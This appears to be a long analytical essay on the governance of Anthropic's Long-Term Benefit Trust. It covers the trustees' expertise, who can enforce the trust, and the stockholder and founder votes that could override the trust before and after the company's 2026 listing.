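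Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar were the trustees when Chris Liddell joined the board in February 2026. loops infers that the trust chose him, because the seats outside the trust's control in the September 2026 Charter corresponded to the two Amodeis and the investors' director. If the seats were already arranged that way in April, the fourth director in the trust-appointed majority that Anthropic announced was Liddell, not Daniela Amodei.

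### What the trustees know about

Critics complain that the trust has moved from AI safety towards national security and public policy. In 2023 Anthropic listed the founding trustees' fields as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. It used the same list on the cover of the S-1 to describe the expertise trustees are intended to have. Shah, Fontaine, Ben Bernanke and Christopher Stubbs have all made their careers outside AI safety. Shah runs a health charity, and Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank. Bernanke is an economist who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, and Stubbs is an astrophysicist at Harvard.

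The founding trust had less expertise in AI safety than the complaint suggests. Only Christiano was a technical AI safety researcher. Matheny already represented national security, and the other three ran charities, although many people in Robinson's movement regard AI as a threat to human survival. Christiano left more than a year before Fontaine arrived, so the security experts did not push the safety experts out.

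The trust's later choices support the critics more strongly. It has appointed four people since Christiano left, and none was an AI safety researcher. Cuéllar came closest, since he had co-led California's working group on frontier AI models, but he was a lawyer and stayed for about seven months.

Anthropic justified each appointment by citing an effect of AI that it expected to become more important. Fontaine had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department, and the company said his appointment addressed the growing overlap between AI capabilities and geopolitical risk. Dario Amodei linked the appointment to his belief that democratic nations must keep the lead in responsible AI development. In January 2026, Shah explained the choice of Cuéllar by saying that the trust needed leaders who understood how AI was changing the balance of power between nations (Anthropic, 2026).

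Daniela Amodei explained Bernanke's appointment by saying that AI might have the largest economic effects of any technology in modern history, and that his judgement would help the company anticipate its effects on workers. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, called him a heavyweight for a governance structure that critics still question. Amodei praised Stubbs's record of following the data "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field", and Shah praised his leadership of large scientific projects. Stubbs was on one of the teams that discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which few physicists had expected. He has also written about whether scientists can reproduce research done with AI.

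These are good reasons to consult all four, but weaker reasons to choose them as supervisors. Anthropic said that Bernanke would contribute to its economic research, and a trustee who helps a company's researchers may find it harder to decide that its managers need replacing.

The gap in expertise would matter most if management offered a technical argument for dropping a safeguard. For example, it might tell the trustees that the last four weeks of outside testing were pointless because automated tests now find the same faults in two weeks. Christiano could have looked at the tests and judged the claim himself. Bernanke would have to rely on experts, and choose between them if they disagreed. He also relied on staff at the Federal Reserve, but as an economist he could tell when their work was poor.

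The present trustees' experience of running institutions does help with their main task, which is choosing directors. Independent safety experts are also hard to find, because many have worked at the leading AI companies or hope to. Christiano himself had worked with Dario Amodei at OpenAI. Bernanke has a Nobel Prize and no career to protect, and if he resigned in protest, the press would quickly report it.

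Even so, the critics have the better case. Nobody has proposed that all five trustees be AI safety researchers. One seat is still empty as of October 2026, so the trust could answer most of the criticism with its next appointment, without replacing any current trustee.

### The enforcement clause

Since the trust has no beneficiaries, the Trust Agreement has to specify who can sue the trustees. As Morley and colleagues described it in 2023, the agreement authorises the company to enforce the trust, along with groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough percentage of the company's equity for long enough. Their description doesn't give the percentage or the length of time.

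Some readers thought the enforcement clause could be used to make the trustees powerless. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had already pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust on terms that Anthropic had not published. On the most worrying reading, the enforcement clause gave large investors, such as Amazon and Google, a second way to overrule the trust, by telling the trustees what it required and dismissing them if they disagreed.

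Lawyers use "enforce" in a narrower sense, to mean asking a court to make the trustees carry out the trust's terms. The daughter enforces her mother's trust when she sues her uncle over the boat, but she cannot use that lawsuit to rewrite the trust or run it herself. Delaware's statute on purpose trusts treats enforcement this way, and Morley and colleagues cite that statute for the enforcement clause. They present the clause alongside the one-year terms as a way to hold trustees accountable, and they discuss separately the stockholder supermajority that could change the trust. If the clause already let a smaller group of stockholders override the trustees, there would have been little need for the supermajority.

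The narrower reading is therefore much more likely. Suppose the trustees elect a director who votes to keep the six weeks of testing. A rival releases its model first, Anthropic's shares fall by a fifth, and a group of funds that meets the conditions sues. The funds would probably lose if they complained only about the share price, because the trustees' purpose allows them to weigh the public's interests against the stockholders'. The funds would have a better case if the trustees had failed to consult the company when the Trust Agreement required it. A judge might then order the trustees to consult the company and decide again, and they could reach the same decision.

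Stockholders could still use the clause to pressure trustees who had broken no rule. Stockholders' financial interests are part of the trust's purpose, so a group could always allege that the trustees had ignored those interests. Even a weak lawsuit takes up time and may force the trustees to hand over their emails. The trustees do this work for a fee, alongside other jobs. A trustee who expected to be sued might choose a director more accommodating to stockholders to avoid it.

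The conditions on who can sue limit this danger. A fund cannot buy shares, sue immediately and sell when the price jumps. That matters more now that anyone can buy Class A stock on the exchange. Amazon and Google, which invested in 2023, are more likely to meet the conditions than a fund that bought at the listing. The clause as described is based on equity rather than votes, so Class N shares might qualify and the Class F share might not. The co-founders could still sue as Class A holders if their stake is large enough. Anthropic may have revised these conditions as part of the listing.

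A larger weakness is that the people who can sue may have little reason to. During the 17 months when the trust had not yet filled its majority of the board seats, anyone who thought the trustees were neglecting their duty had to persuade the company or a large group of stockholders to go to court. Filling the seats would have reduced the influence of both. Morley and colleagues do not list outside safety organisations or members of the public among those who can sue, and they include employees only if they own enough stock between them.

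The company is also poorly placed to enforce the trustees' duties. Its board would normally decide whether to sue, and the trustees elect much of that board, so directors would have to vote to sue the people who can remove them. A suit would most likely follow a quarrel between the trustees and management. Managers would have no reason to complain about trustees who had grown too friendly with them, though that failure would most endanger the Trust as a safeguard.

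Anthropic could fix this by also giving an outsider, such as a university or an AI safety organisation, the right to sue. The outsider could then ask a judge to make the trustees fill an empty seat. But it might also bring weak cases, for instance if its leaders opposed developing advanced AI altogether, so the agreement would have to limit it to clear breaches of duty.

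## How stockholders could change the trust before the listing

Stockholders who dislike a decision by the trustees will seldom be able to prove in court that they broke a rule, so they may prefer to change the rules. Under the 2023 structure, before stockholders approved new terms for the listing in September 2026, a large enough stockholder vote could change the trust or take away its powers even if every trustee objected.

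### Three ways to amend the trust

The trust's powers came from the Charter, the Trust Agreement and the main contracts between the trust and the company. According to Morley and colleagues, all of these documents used the same procedures for any amendment that could materially alter the trust or its rights:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on the change.
- The trustees and Anthropic's directors could agree on the change without the stockholders, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
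- A supermajority of stockholders could make the change without the trustees' consent.

Early in 2024, the trustees could have extended their one-year terms to three years with the directors' agreement. From November 2024, when the trust gained the right to a third seat on the five-member board, they would have needed the stockholders' approval. Morley and colleagues do not explain why the requirement changed then, but without the change the trustees could have elected a friendly board and agreed with it to give themselves ten-year terms.

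Anthropic expected to make most changes with the trustees' agreement. It kept the supermajority override because the trust was an experiment, and the trustees themselves might be the problem. For example, they might quarrel so badly that they stopped electing directors, or use their seats to promote a political cause. If every change needed their consent, nobody else could fix the trust.

Morley and colleagues add that the override protects stockholders' interests against the trustees' actions. This is a different purpose from repairing a bad design, because trustees may do what the founders hoped they would do and still hurt stockholders. For example, if trustees insist on six weeks of safety testing while a rival takes Anthropic's customers, stockholders could lose a lot of money. The published threshold requires only enough votes, and stockholders don't have to show that the trust has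 failed.

Anthropic tried to limit this danger by making the override harder to use over time. It expected to need fewer adjustments as it learned how the trust worked, and it wanted the trust to withstand attempts to get around it as more powerful AI raised the stakes. A higher threshold also makes it harder to remove bad trustees, so Anthropic was betting that serious flaws would show up early.

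### The separate vote of a class of stock

An override without the trustees' consent is harder to write into a Delaware charter than it sounds. By default, Delaware law gives a class of stock a separate vote on any charter amendment that would change its powers, preferences or special rights for the worse, even if its shares carry no other voting rights.

Suppose a company has 900 ordinary shares and 100 preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend of $10 a year. The ordinary stockholders want to cut that dividend to $2. All 900 ordinary shares can vote for the amendment, but it still fails if the holders of 51 preferred shares vote against it.

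The trust holds all of the Class T stock. Under the default rule, it could therefore veto any amendment that took away its right to elect directors.

A charter can set a higher voting threshold than the law requires, as Anthropic's did. It can also replace the separate class vote that applies by default with a combined vote on amendments that change only the number of shares the company may issue. For example, the charter of Alphabet, Google's parent company, lets a majority of the voting power of its common stock, voting together, raise or lower the number of authorised shares in any class.

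Delaware's statute has no similar exception for amendments that harm a class's rights, but a charter can make those rights conditional from the start. In the example, it could set the preferred dividend at $10 unless the holders of 85 per cent of the ordinary shares vote to reduce it to $2. Such a vote would not require a charter amendment, because the company would only be following the terms on which the preferred stockholders bought their shares.

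Anthropic's lawyers may have relied on a condition of this kind, or on the trust agreeing in advance to accept the vote's result. The Charter called the required vote the "Transfer Approval Threshold", which suggests that the same vote could also approve transferring the Class T stock to another holder. Such a transfer would end the trustees' power without changing the stock's rights.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who published the threshold in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found a clause that seemed to conflict with it. As he read the clause, Anthropic could not take power from the holder of the Class T stock until the trust itself chose to convert the stock, so the Charter would contain no override. He said this reading seemed "crazy" and suspected that he had misunderstood the clause. He is probably right to doubt it, since there would have been little reason to define a detailed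 threshold for a change that the Charter forbade.

### The thresholds in the Charter

Under the Charter that Stein-Perlman obtained in June 2024, stockholders could reach the threshold for an override either through a combined vote of all the voting stock or by winning separate votes in three groups. A holder who wanted to stop an override therefore had to be able to block both routes.

| Vote | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
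|---|---|---|
| **Combined vote** of all voting stock | At least 75% | At least 85% |
| **Group votes**, all three needed: | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| All other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |

Investors in a start-up usually buy preferred stock, which carries rights that common stock lacks, such as being repaid first if someone buys the company. Investors bought the Series A preferred stock in 2021, in Anthropic's first large funding round.

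Both methods excluded non-voting preferred stock. The combined vote also excluded any votes attached to the Class T stock, so the trust could not help defeat an attempt to override it.

Common stock held by employees other than the founders counted only in the combined vote. The founders and preferred stockholders could therefore use the group votes to override the trust even if every other employee objected. Many of Anthropic's staff joined because of its safety mission, so the lack of a separate vote for these employees was a real omission.

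The percentages applied to all outstanding voting shares, so not voting had the same effect as voting no. Suppose a company has 600 voting shares and an override needs 85 per cent, or 510. If the holders of 100 shares don't vote, the override fails even if the other 500 shares are all voted for it.

The higher thresholds took effect in November 2025, one year after the trust gained the right to its third seat.

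This fits poorly with Anthropic's 2023 account, in which the required supermajorities increased as the trust's power phased in. The thresholds rose only once, a year after the last stage of the phase-in. Until then, the group votes needed only simple majorities, though a simple majority in each of three groups is harder to win than one overall. Stein-Perlman called Anthropic's description "odd and misleading" if it referred to these rules, but acknowledged that it might refer to the Trust Agreement instead.

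Waiting a year is sensible in principle because it lets stockholders watch a board with a trust-elected majority at work before the trust becomes harder to change. But in those twelve months Anthropic announced only one new director as the trust's choice. The threshold rose on schedule even though stockholders had probably not seen the trust use the power they were meant to judge.

The threshold for the Series A stock instead fell slightly, from more than half to exactly half. The holders of more than half of that stock could defeat the group votes on their own, leaving only the combined vote. This gave the Series A investors a say far out of proportion to the money they had put in. According to a comment on Stein-Perlman's post, the round raised $124 million, from investors who included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Mowshowitz says Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026,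 more than a thousand times as much.

### The board's part in an override

According to Stein-Perlman, amending the Charter's Class T provisions, or the article that governed amendments, required approval from at least 75 per cent of the board as well as the stockholder vote.

On a full board of five, 75 per cent means four directors. If the trust has elected three of the five, at least two of those three must support the amendment for it to pass. The trustees can remove a director who is about to support it, and with three loyal directors they can block any such amendment. The override then works only if the trustees do not object or fail to act in time.

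This protection depends on the trust filling its seats. From May 2024 to May 2025, Anthropic's board had four members, and Jay Kreps was the only one announced as the trust's choice. If the Charter counted only directors in office, the other three made up 75 per cent and could have approved the amendment without Kreps. If it counted all five seats, including the empty one, they would have needed his vote. Because the trust was slow to appoint directors, it may have lacked a veto for a year.

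Anthropic could also have tried to weaken the trust without touching the Class T provisions, for example by enlarging the board from five seats to nine and giving the four new seats to investors. This would have left the trust with three seats of nine. The rules on the board's make-up were in a separate article without the special protection. Stein-Perlman at first thought this was a loophole, but concluded that the clause protecting the Class T holder closed it.

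Stein-Perlman lists the Class T provisions and the amendment article as specially protected parts of the Charter, but not the article that states Anthropic's public benefit purpose. That article had changed before. Willison (2026) found in the filed versions that the 2021 Charter committed the company to developing AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". If the purpose had no special protection, the trust could best defend it through the directors the trust elected, since the board has to propose any amendment.

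### The smallest stake that blocks an override

To block the combined vote, a stockholder needs enough shares that everyone else together falls short of the threshold. If the threshold is 85 per cent, that means more than 15 per cent of the votes that count. Until November 2025 the threshold was 75 per cent, so a stockholder needed more than 25 per cent to block the vote.

Only voting shares count in the calculation. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares, 400 of which carry no vote. The override needs 85 per cent of the other 600, or 510 shares. A holder of 91 voting shares can block it, because only 509 are left. Those 91 shares are 9.1 per cent of the company's stock but just over 15 per cent of the votes. Someone who holds 300 of the non-voting shares owns 30 per cent of the stock but cannot use them to block the override.

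The best figures for Anthropic's stockholders come from the listing prospectus, which describes holdings in late 2026. The test below therefore applies the last known thresholds of the 2023 structure to ownership just before and after that structure ended.

#### The co-founders

Each of the seven co-founders held between 3.6 and 3.7 per cent of the Class A stock before the offering, according to Financial Express. Together they held about 25.5 per cent, more than the 15 per cent needed to block the combined vote.

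Any five of the seven co-founders could have blocked an override. Five held at least 18 per cent, while four held at most about 14.8 per cent, which was just too little. Any two could have blocked the group votes, because an override needed 75 per cent of the founders' stock and the other five held only about 71 per cent.

Each co-founder's total includes 2,185,400 options and 639,500 restricted stock units (promises of shares), which carry no votes until they become shares. They make up only about 1 per cent of each holding, so removing them changes little. Some of the other Class A stock may have come from preferred stock that carried no vote under the 2023 structure. If so, the co-founders held more than 25.5 per cent of the votes, and four of them might have been enough.

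The co-founders probably held a larger share in 2024, because each later funding round created new shares for investors. If so, they could have blocked the combined vote under the lower threshold, where blocking took more than 25 per cent.

#### Amazon and Google

Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest outside investors. After the listing, Amazon holds 14.7 per cent of all the company's stock and Google 13.7 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Their combined 28.4 per cent looks like more than enough to block an override.

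Amazon and Google hold only Class N stock, which does not vote. The same was true in May 2024, when Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told Time that neither company owned voting shares and that their stock would not count toward any supermajority on the trust's rules. The two companies could therefore neither pass nor block an override.

Much of Amazon's and Google's investment was in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If Amazon converted all of its notes, it would own about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.8 per cent of the company. Amazon has kept an ownership cap that prevents this, and Google has a cap of 14.99 per cent, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). The caps did not affect the override, because both companies chose to convert into non-voting stock.

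Because the Class N stock had no votes, each Class A holder had a larger share of the votes than of all the stock. Amazon's 14.7 per cent of all the stock is 33.9 per cent of the Class N stock, so Class N makes up about 43 per cent of the total and Class A about 57 per cent. The co-founders' 25.5 per cent of the Class A shares was enough to block an override, though those shares were only about 14 per cent of all the stock.

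#### Other investors and employees

No other outside investor is likely to have held a blocking stake on its own. According to Asianet Newsable, Amazon and Alphabet are the only significant shareholders disclosed in the prospectus, which does not name holders of less than 5 per cent of all the stock unless they are selling. An investor with just under 5 per cent, all of it in Class A shares, would have had less than 9 per cent of the votes. Two such investors together could have blocked the combined vote.

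The investors could not have forced an override through the combined vote either. An override required 85 per cent of the votes, and everyone other than the co-founders held about 74.5 per cent.

The figures for employees are the weakest, because Financial Express gives numbers for some executives but no total for the staff. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, had 9,497,900 shares including options, but he held only 153,960 outright. If other employees hold much of their stake as options, their share of the votes would have been far smaller than their share of the company's value.

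| Holder | Reported stake | Share of votes in the combined vote | Could block it alone under the 85% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders together | 3.6 to 3.7% of Class A each, before the offering | About 25.5% | Yes |
| One co-founder | 3.6 to 3.7% of Class A, before the offering | About 3.6% | No |
| Amazon | 14.7% of all stock, after the listing | None | No |
| Google | 13.7% of all stock, after the listing | None | No |
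| Any other outside investor | Probably under 5% of all stock | Under 9% | No |
| Employees other than the co-founders | No total reported | Unknown | Unknown |

The 2023 structure therefore protected the trust well against investors as long as most of the co-founders supported it, but it protected the trust less well against the co-founders. If all seven wanted an override, they needed about four-fifths of the remaining votes, or the support of half of the Series A stock and three-quarters of the other voting preferred stock. Investors who were worried about the trust might well have agreed, and the trust would then have depended on the directors it had elected.

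### Was the trust powerless?

When Stein-Perlman wrote *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* in May 2024, a few weeks before he obtained the Charter, the public did not know how many votes an override needed. If two or three friendly investors could reach the threshold, the trust might lose its powers as soon as it did something they disliked.

Stein-Perlman argued that stockholders could constrain the trustees without holding the vote. If the trustees believed that replacing the chief executive would lead stockholders to abolish the trust, they might leave him in place. An observer would see no override and might conclude that the trust was safe.

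He also suspected that Anthropic kept the percentages secret because the details were weak. The company often pointed to the trust as evidence that it would put safety before profit, and it could easily have published a few percentages. He could think of no other good reason not to. His suspicion was reasonable, but the secrecy was weak evidence for it, because companies often keep their agreements with investors private out of habit or because the investors want them to.

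Stein-Perlman accepted that someone else might need to step in if the trust collapsed or acted illegitimately. He objected to the secrecy, and suggested that Anthropic could let an outside auditor read the Trust Agreement and publish an opinion of it.

The size of Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic shows that they expected to profit, but it is weak evidence of their legal rights. Some readers argued that Amazon and Google would hardly put billions of dollars into a company whose trustees could halt its work for months or years, so they must have had some way to stop the trustees. Others replied that investors often accept a risk of losing everything when the likely gains are large enough. Amazon and Google may also have thought a long pause unlikely.

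A few weeks later, the Charter answered part of Stein-Perlman's question by giving the thresholds and confirming that non-voting preferred stock did not count. It also contained the 75 per cent board requirement, which Anthropic's 2023 announcement had not mentioned. Stein-Perlman described the absence of anything bad as "a small positive update". He tentatively called the threshold "super reasonable", though he could not finish working out who held which shares because only some of the Series C shares voted.

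He first judged the lower thresholds less favourably, calling them "pretty low" until November 2025, and that judgement was the better one. Because the seven co-founders held roughly equal stakes, four of them made up a majority of the founders' stock. Beyond that, they needed only simple majorities of the Series A stock and of the other voting preferred stock. Until the trust had filled its seats, when it had the fewest directors to defend it, they also needed enough of the other directors to make up 75 per cent of the board.

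By 2025, Anthropic's defenders were saying that the amendments needed to remove the trust's majority would be extremely difficult to pass, and that critics badly misunderstood who held which shares. The prospectus figures support the defenders on the combined vote. But they don't show how the Series A and later preferred stock was divided among investors, so nobody can tell from them how hard it would have been to win the group votes.

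Anthropic could also have changed who could block an override by issuing new voting shares. Suppose five co-founders held 18 per cent of the votes and the company sold new shares equal to a quarter of the existing voting stock. Their stake would fall to 14.4 per cent, too little to block the combined vote. The trust had a right to five days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half of the total voting power, but the new shares would carry only 20 per cent. Stein-Perlman thought he would have preferred a limit of 2 per cent, although he did not know how much trouble that would cause the company. A limit that low would have given the trust notice of many ordinary funding rounds, but giving notice takes little effort, and the trustees could have ignored most of the notices.

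The largest gap in the evidence was the Trust Agreement. Morley and colleagues say that the supermajority override applied to it as well as to the Charter, but they do not mention a requirement for board approval. Stockholders might therefore have been able to rewrite the agreement, for example to let the company choose the trustees. The Class T stock would have kept all its rights, so Delaware's separate class vote would not have applied. The new trustees could then have replaced every director the old ones had elected.

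That would still have required a very large stockholder vote if the agreement used the Charter's thresholds, as Morley and colleagues' account implies. But the 75 per cent board requirement, which was the trust's strongest protection once it had filled its seats, might not have applied. Stein-Perlman asked Anthropic to publish the agreement, or at least to let someone he trusted read it in confidence and report any serious concerns. Without either, outsiders could not check how well the agreement protected the people who controlled the Class T stock, though they could check how well the Charter protected the stock itself.

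## How the trust can be overruled since the listing

Anthropic had to change its 2023 rule for overriding the trust when it listed on the stock market. Two of the three group votes under that rule belonged to holders of preferred stock, which companies normally convert into common stock when they list. Anthropic named only classes of common stock in its registration statement, so nobody would have been left to cast those two votes after the listing. When the company wrote the new rule, it also gave its co-founders half of the general vote.

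### How Anthropic adopted the 2026 structure

Weinberg and Pau reported in August 2026 that the company was preparing stock with extra votes, which its leaders had never had before. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking stockholders to approve the plan. Palantir, a data analysis company, gives its three founders stock whose votes adjust to keep their combined total just under 50 per cent, as long as they hold a minimum number of shares. Anthropic set its figure just over 50 per cent, so its founders need nobody else's votes to win.

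Four days later, Reuters described a copy of the draft filing in a report that The Straits Times ran as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The draft already contained the Founder LLC, the 50.1 per cent and four board seats for the trust. Management had therefore put the structure into the prospectus at about the time it asked stockholders to approve it, and presumably expected them to do so.

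Creating the stronger class of stock required a charter amendment, which in Delaware ordinarily needs a proposal from the board and a majority of the outstanding votes. A new, stronger class does not by itself entitle the weaker classes to a separate vote. Delaware courts look at whether the amendment changes a class's own rights, and lost influence alone does not count. If the co-founders held about a quarter of the votes, as the prospectus figures suggest, they needed only about a third of the remaining votes for a majority. The preferred stockholders may also have had contractual rights to approve a new class.

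The old rules set a higher bar for material changes to the trust's own rights, requiring either the agreement of both the trustees and the stockholders or a supermajority large enough to act without the trustees. Whether the 2026 structure made a material change depends partly on what rights the trust had before. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, found that the trust had held the right to elect four directors since February 2026, under Anthropic's private-company charter, so the listing did not reduce the number of seats. But the Class T stock lost its limited economic rights, and the trust needs an additional approval for one of its four directors. If Anthropic added that condition for the listing, it reduced the trust's power to elect directors in a way that mattered.

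The trustees probably consented. If Anthropic had overruled them, it would have had to warn investors about it in the filing a few weeks later, and reporters searching the filing for surprises would hardly have missed the warning. This is only an inference, since the reports of the request for approval mention stockholders and not trustees. Consent would also be little evidence of how hard the trustees bargained. The trust had three members in September, so two could have consented for it if a majority was enough. A fourth had left the month before to work for Anthropic.

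Anthropic issued the Class F share to the founders' company for $7, according to Trading Center's *Azioni Anthropic, raccolta da 119,5 miliardi e controllo separato*, an Italian article on the final Charter that Anthropic filed with the SEC on 25 November.

### Four founders and half the votes

The Class F share has no fixed number of votes. The Charter recalculates its weight for each stockholder vote, so that it always carries 50.1 per cent of the total on general matters. If all the other shares together have V votes, the Class F share has:

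V × 501 ÷ 499, rounded up to a whole number

In Trading Center's example, the other shares have 499 votes and the Class F share has 501, or 50.1 per cent of the total. If Anthropic issues new shares until the others have 998 votes, the Class F share has 1,002, which is still 50.1 per cent. Anthropic now has very roughly 7.8 billion Class A shares, so its one Class F share carries about 31 million more votes than all of them together.

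The co-founders can also vote their own Class A shares, and they can vote them differently from the Class F share. Before the offering they held about 25.5 per cent of Class A. The new shares cut that to about 22 per cent, or 11 per cent of the general vote. If all seven agree, they cast about 61 per cent of the general vote, including the Class F share.

Each continuing founder has one vote in Founder LLC, regardless of stake, and a majority decides how to cast the Class F share. Protos, a news site, points out that any four of the seven can therefore direct 50.1 per cent of the general vote. Dario Amodei and his sister would need two others to do so. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, is not a member, although the company acknowledges in the prospectus that people often call him a co-founder.

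Some decisions need more than a simple majority of the members, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus. If the members reach no majority, the Class F share generally follows the Class A vote, as long as a quorum has taken part. Suppose one founder has left and the other six are split three against three on a stockholder proposal. If 70 per cent of the Class A votes are in favour, the Class F share casts 70 per cent of its votes in favour, so public investors decide the matter and the proposal wins by 70 to 30.

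#### What ends the share

Founders can lose their place in the LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to The Straits Times. For the arrangement to continue, three of the seven founders must keep a minimum number of shares, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), which relayed The Information's report.

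The minimum shareholding seems to be low. Lichtenberg wrote that each co-founder could give away 98 per cent of his or her shares and still have a say over the controlling vote. That implies a minimum of about 2 per cent of each founder's present holding, or nearly 5 million shares. The founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity. Fulfilling the pledge would leave each with about 49 million shares, enough to keep control.

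The number of founders needed to direct the share falls as members leave, from four out of seven or six, to three out of five or four, to two out of three. If four founders retired, two of the remaining three could cast 50.1 per cent of the general vote, unless the decision required a higher threshold.

The process of ending the share starts once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. Libnanews reports that Anthropic takes the share back without payment 450 days after that, almost eighteen months after the number of eligible founders fell below three. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement.

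Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, a blog post by a Claude user, notes that this could happen in five years or in thirty. It could take even longer if departing founders can hand over their places, in which case the Class F share could outlast the people whose judgement was the reason for creating it. In September, The Straits Times counted "co-founders or their successors" towards the number that must remain, but accounts of the October and November filings mention only founders.

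### What the other classes can decide

Class A holders share 49.9 per cent of the general vote, and Anthropic warns them in the prospectus that they generally cannot change the outcome "regardless of how they vote". That includes the election of the three directors whom the trust does not elect. In the draft that Reuters saw, those directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and a third person not yet named.

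Class N holders vote only where the law requires it, for example on an amendment that would cut dividends on Class N stock but not on Class A stock. An amendment ending the trust's powers would not change Class N holders' rights, so Amazon and Google would probably have no vote on it.

A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share, with one vote, when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. As long as the Class F share exists, this does not change who controls the general vote, because the Class F share's voting weight rises to match. Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund also holds Class N stock, 846.8 million shares according to Lichtenberg, so the company did not give itself a block of votes through the fund.

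Class E, the employees' stock, is the hardest to describe, because Anthropic says on the S-1's cover only that it votes on "certain limited matters". Before the filing, The Information reported that the stock would serve as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. A tie can hardly occur in the general vote, where one share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes, so the description makes sense only if Class E settles disagreements between two bodies, most likely the founders and the trust.

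### The rule for overruling the trust

One of Mowshowitz's main conclusions from the S-1 is that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees". Libnanews reports that the Class T share has its own conditions of amendment, separate from the rules for ordinary matters, so the founders cannot vote it away with their 50.1 per cent. Class E has a vote on limited matters and was meant to break ties. A rule under which the employees settle a dispute between the founders and the trust would explain all of this.

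None of these accounts gives the threshold. Mowshowitz's summary does not state what share of the employees must agree, or whether four founders are enough, and Libnanews mentions the conditions of amendment without listing them. If the combined vote from the 2023 structure still applied, an override would need 85 per cent of all the votes outside Class T. The co-founders now cast about 61 per cent, so they would need another 24 points from outside holders of Class A, who could block them with about two-fifths of their own votes. The employees' support would not be enough, contrary to Mowshowitz's reading. He may have misread the filing, but it is far more likely that Anthropic replaced the old percentages, because it created a class of stock for employees at the same time.

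#### The board's part

If the board had to propose an override, as it must for an ordinary Charter amendment, the trust would have a strong defence. The three directors it chooses freely would vote against proposing its abolition, so the founders' three directors would need the vote of the seventh, whom neither side controls alone.

Founders and employees could overrule the trust without the board if Anthropic wrote the override into the terms of the Class T share. The share would then carry the right to elect directors until the founders and employees voted to end it. No amendment would be necessary, so the board would not have to propose one. Mowshowitz's summary fits this version better, although he may have meant only that founders and employees can supply the stockholder vote for an amendment by themselves.

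Anthropic seems no longer able to get around the trust by adding board seats to dilute the directors it elects. Under the final Charter, as Trading Center describes it, the trust elects the smallest number of directors that makes a majority, subject to conditions on one of them. That is four on a board of seven, and it would be five if Anthropic enlarged the board to nine.

#### The Trust Agreement

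Rewriting the Trust Agreement to let the company choose the trustees is still the other way to get around the Class T share. In the final prospectus, according to Zinner, existing trustees still appoint new ones by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee, and still serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit.

In the 2023 structure, the trustees could change the trust agreement together with the stockholders. If Anthropic kept that method, and if "the stockholders" means the holders of a majority of the general vote, then Founder LLC has filled that role since the listing. A majority of the trustees and four founders could then rewrite the agreement, and public investors could not stop them. The approval requirement was originally meant to bring in a party that the trustees had not chosen, and Founder LLC still meets that description. But it is a weaker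 check than it looks, because founders and trustees might both like some changes, such as five-year terms for trustees who get on well with management.

#### Can outside investors start or block an override?

Class A investors almost certainly cannot start the process of overruling the trust. They can put proposals to an annual meeting, but the Class F vote can defeat them, and a proposal to amend the Charter would also need the board's approval. Nor can the investors replace the board, because the trust elects four of its members and the founders' share determines the other three.

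Whether outside Class A holders can block an override depends on the missing threshold. If an override needs only the founders and the employees, even a fund that owned every Class A share on the market could not stop it. If it also needs a separate majority of Class A, outside holders have a veto, because they hold about 78 per cent of the class. No report mentions such a requirement, and Anthropic's blunt warning to Class A buyers makes it unlikely. The investors most likely to want the trust gone have therefore probably lost the influence they had before the listing, when an override needed either their votes in the combined count or the votes of the preferred stock that some of them held.

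### Two votes worked through

Suppose the dispute over testing has gone on for a year. The trust's directors have insisted on six weeks of outside testing for every new model, rivals have released their models sooner, and several founders want to end the trust's right to elect directors. Employees hold 100,000 Class E votes (a number chosen for convenience) and cast 80,000 of them.

All seven founders are in favour of ending the trust's powers, which is enough under any threshold that applies to them. The employees are divided, with 44,000 votes in favour, 36,000 against and 20,000 not cast, so the result depends on the majority the Charter requires of them. If it requires a majority of the votes cast, 55 per cent is enough and the trust loses its powers. If it requires a majority of all Class E votes, the motion needs more than 50,000 and fails, because the votes not cast count as opposed.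 If it requires two-thirds of the votes cast, the motion needs about 53,300 and fails.

Now suppose the employees vote the same way but the founders split, four in favour and three against. If a simple majority of the LLC is enough, the whole Class F share goes to the four. The other three can still vote their own Class A shares, about 9 per cent of the class, against the motion, but this has no effect unless Class A counts. Four founders and a narrow majority of the staff who voted would have ended the trust's control of the board, over the objections of three of the seven people who are supposed to be the best stewards of the company's mission.

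Libnanews' report that some decisions need a higher threshold gives a reason to doubt that this would happen. Ending the trust's powers is an obvious candidate for that list. The results under some plausible rules differ sharply:

| Assumed rule | Founders 7–0, employees 55–45 | Founders 4–3, employees 55–45 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of founders and of employee votes cast | Passes | Passes |
| Five of seven founders and a majority of employee votes cast | Passes | Fails |
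| Majority of founders and two-thirds of employee votes cast | Fails | Fails |
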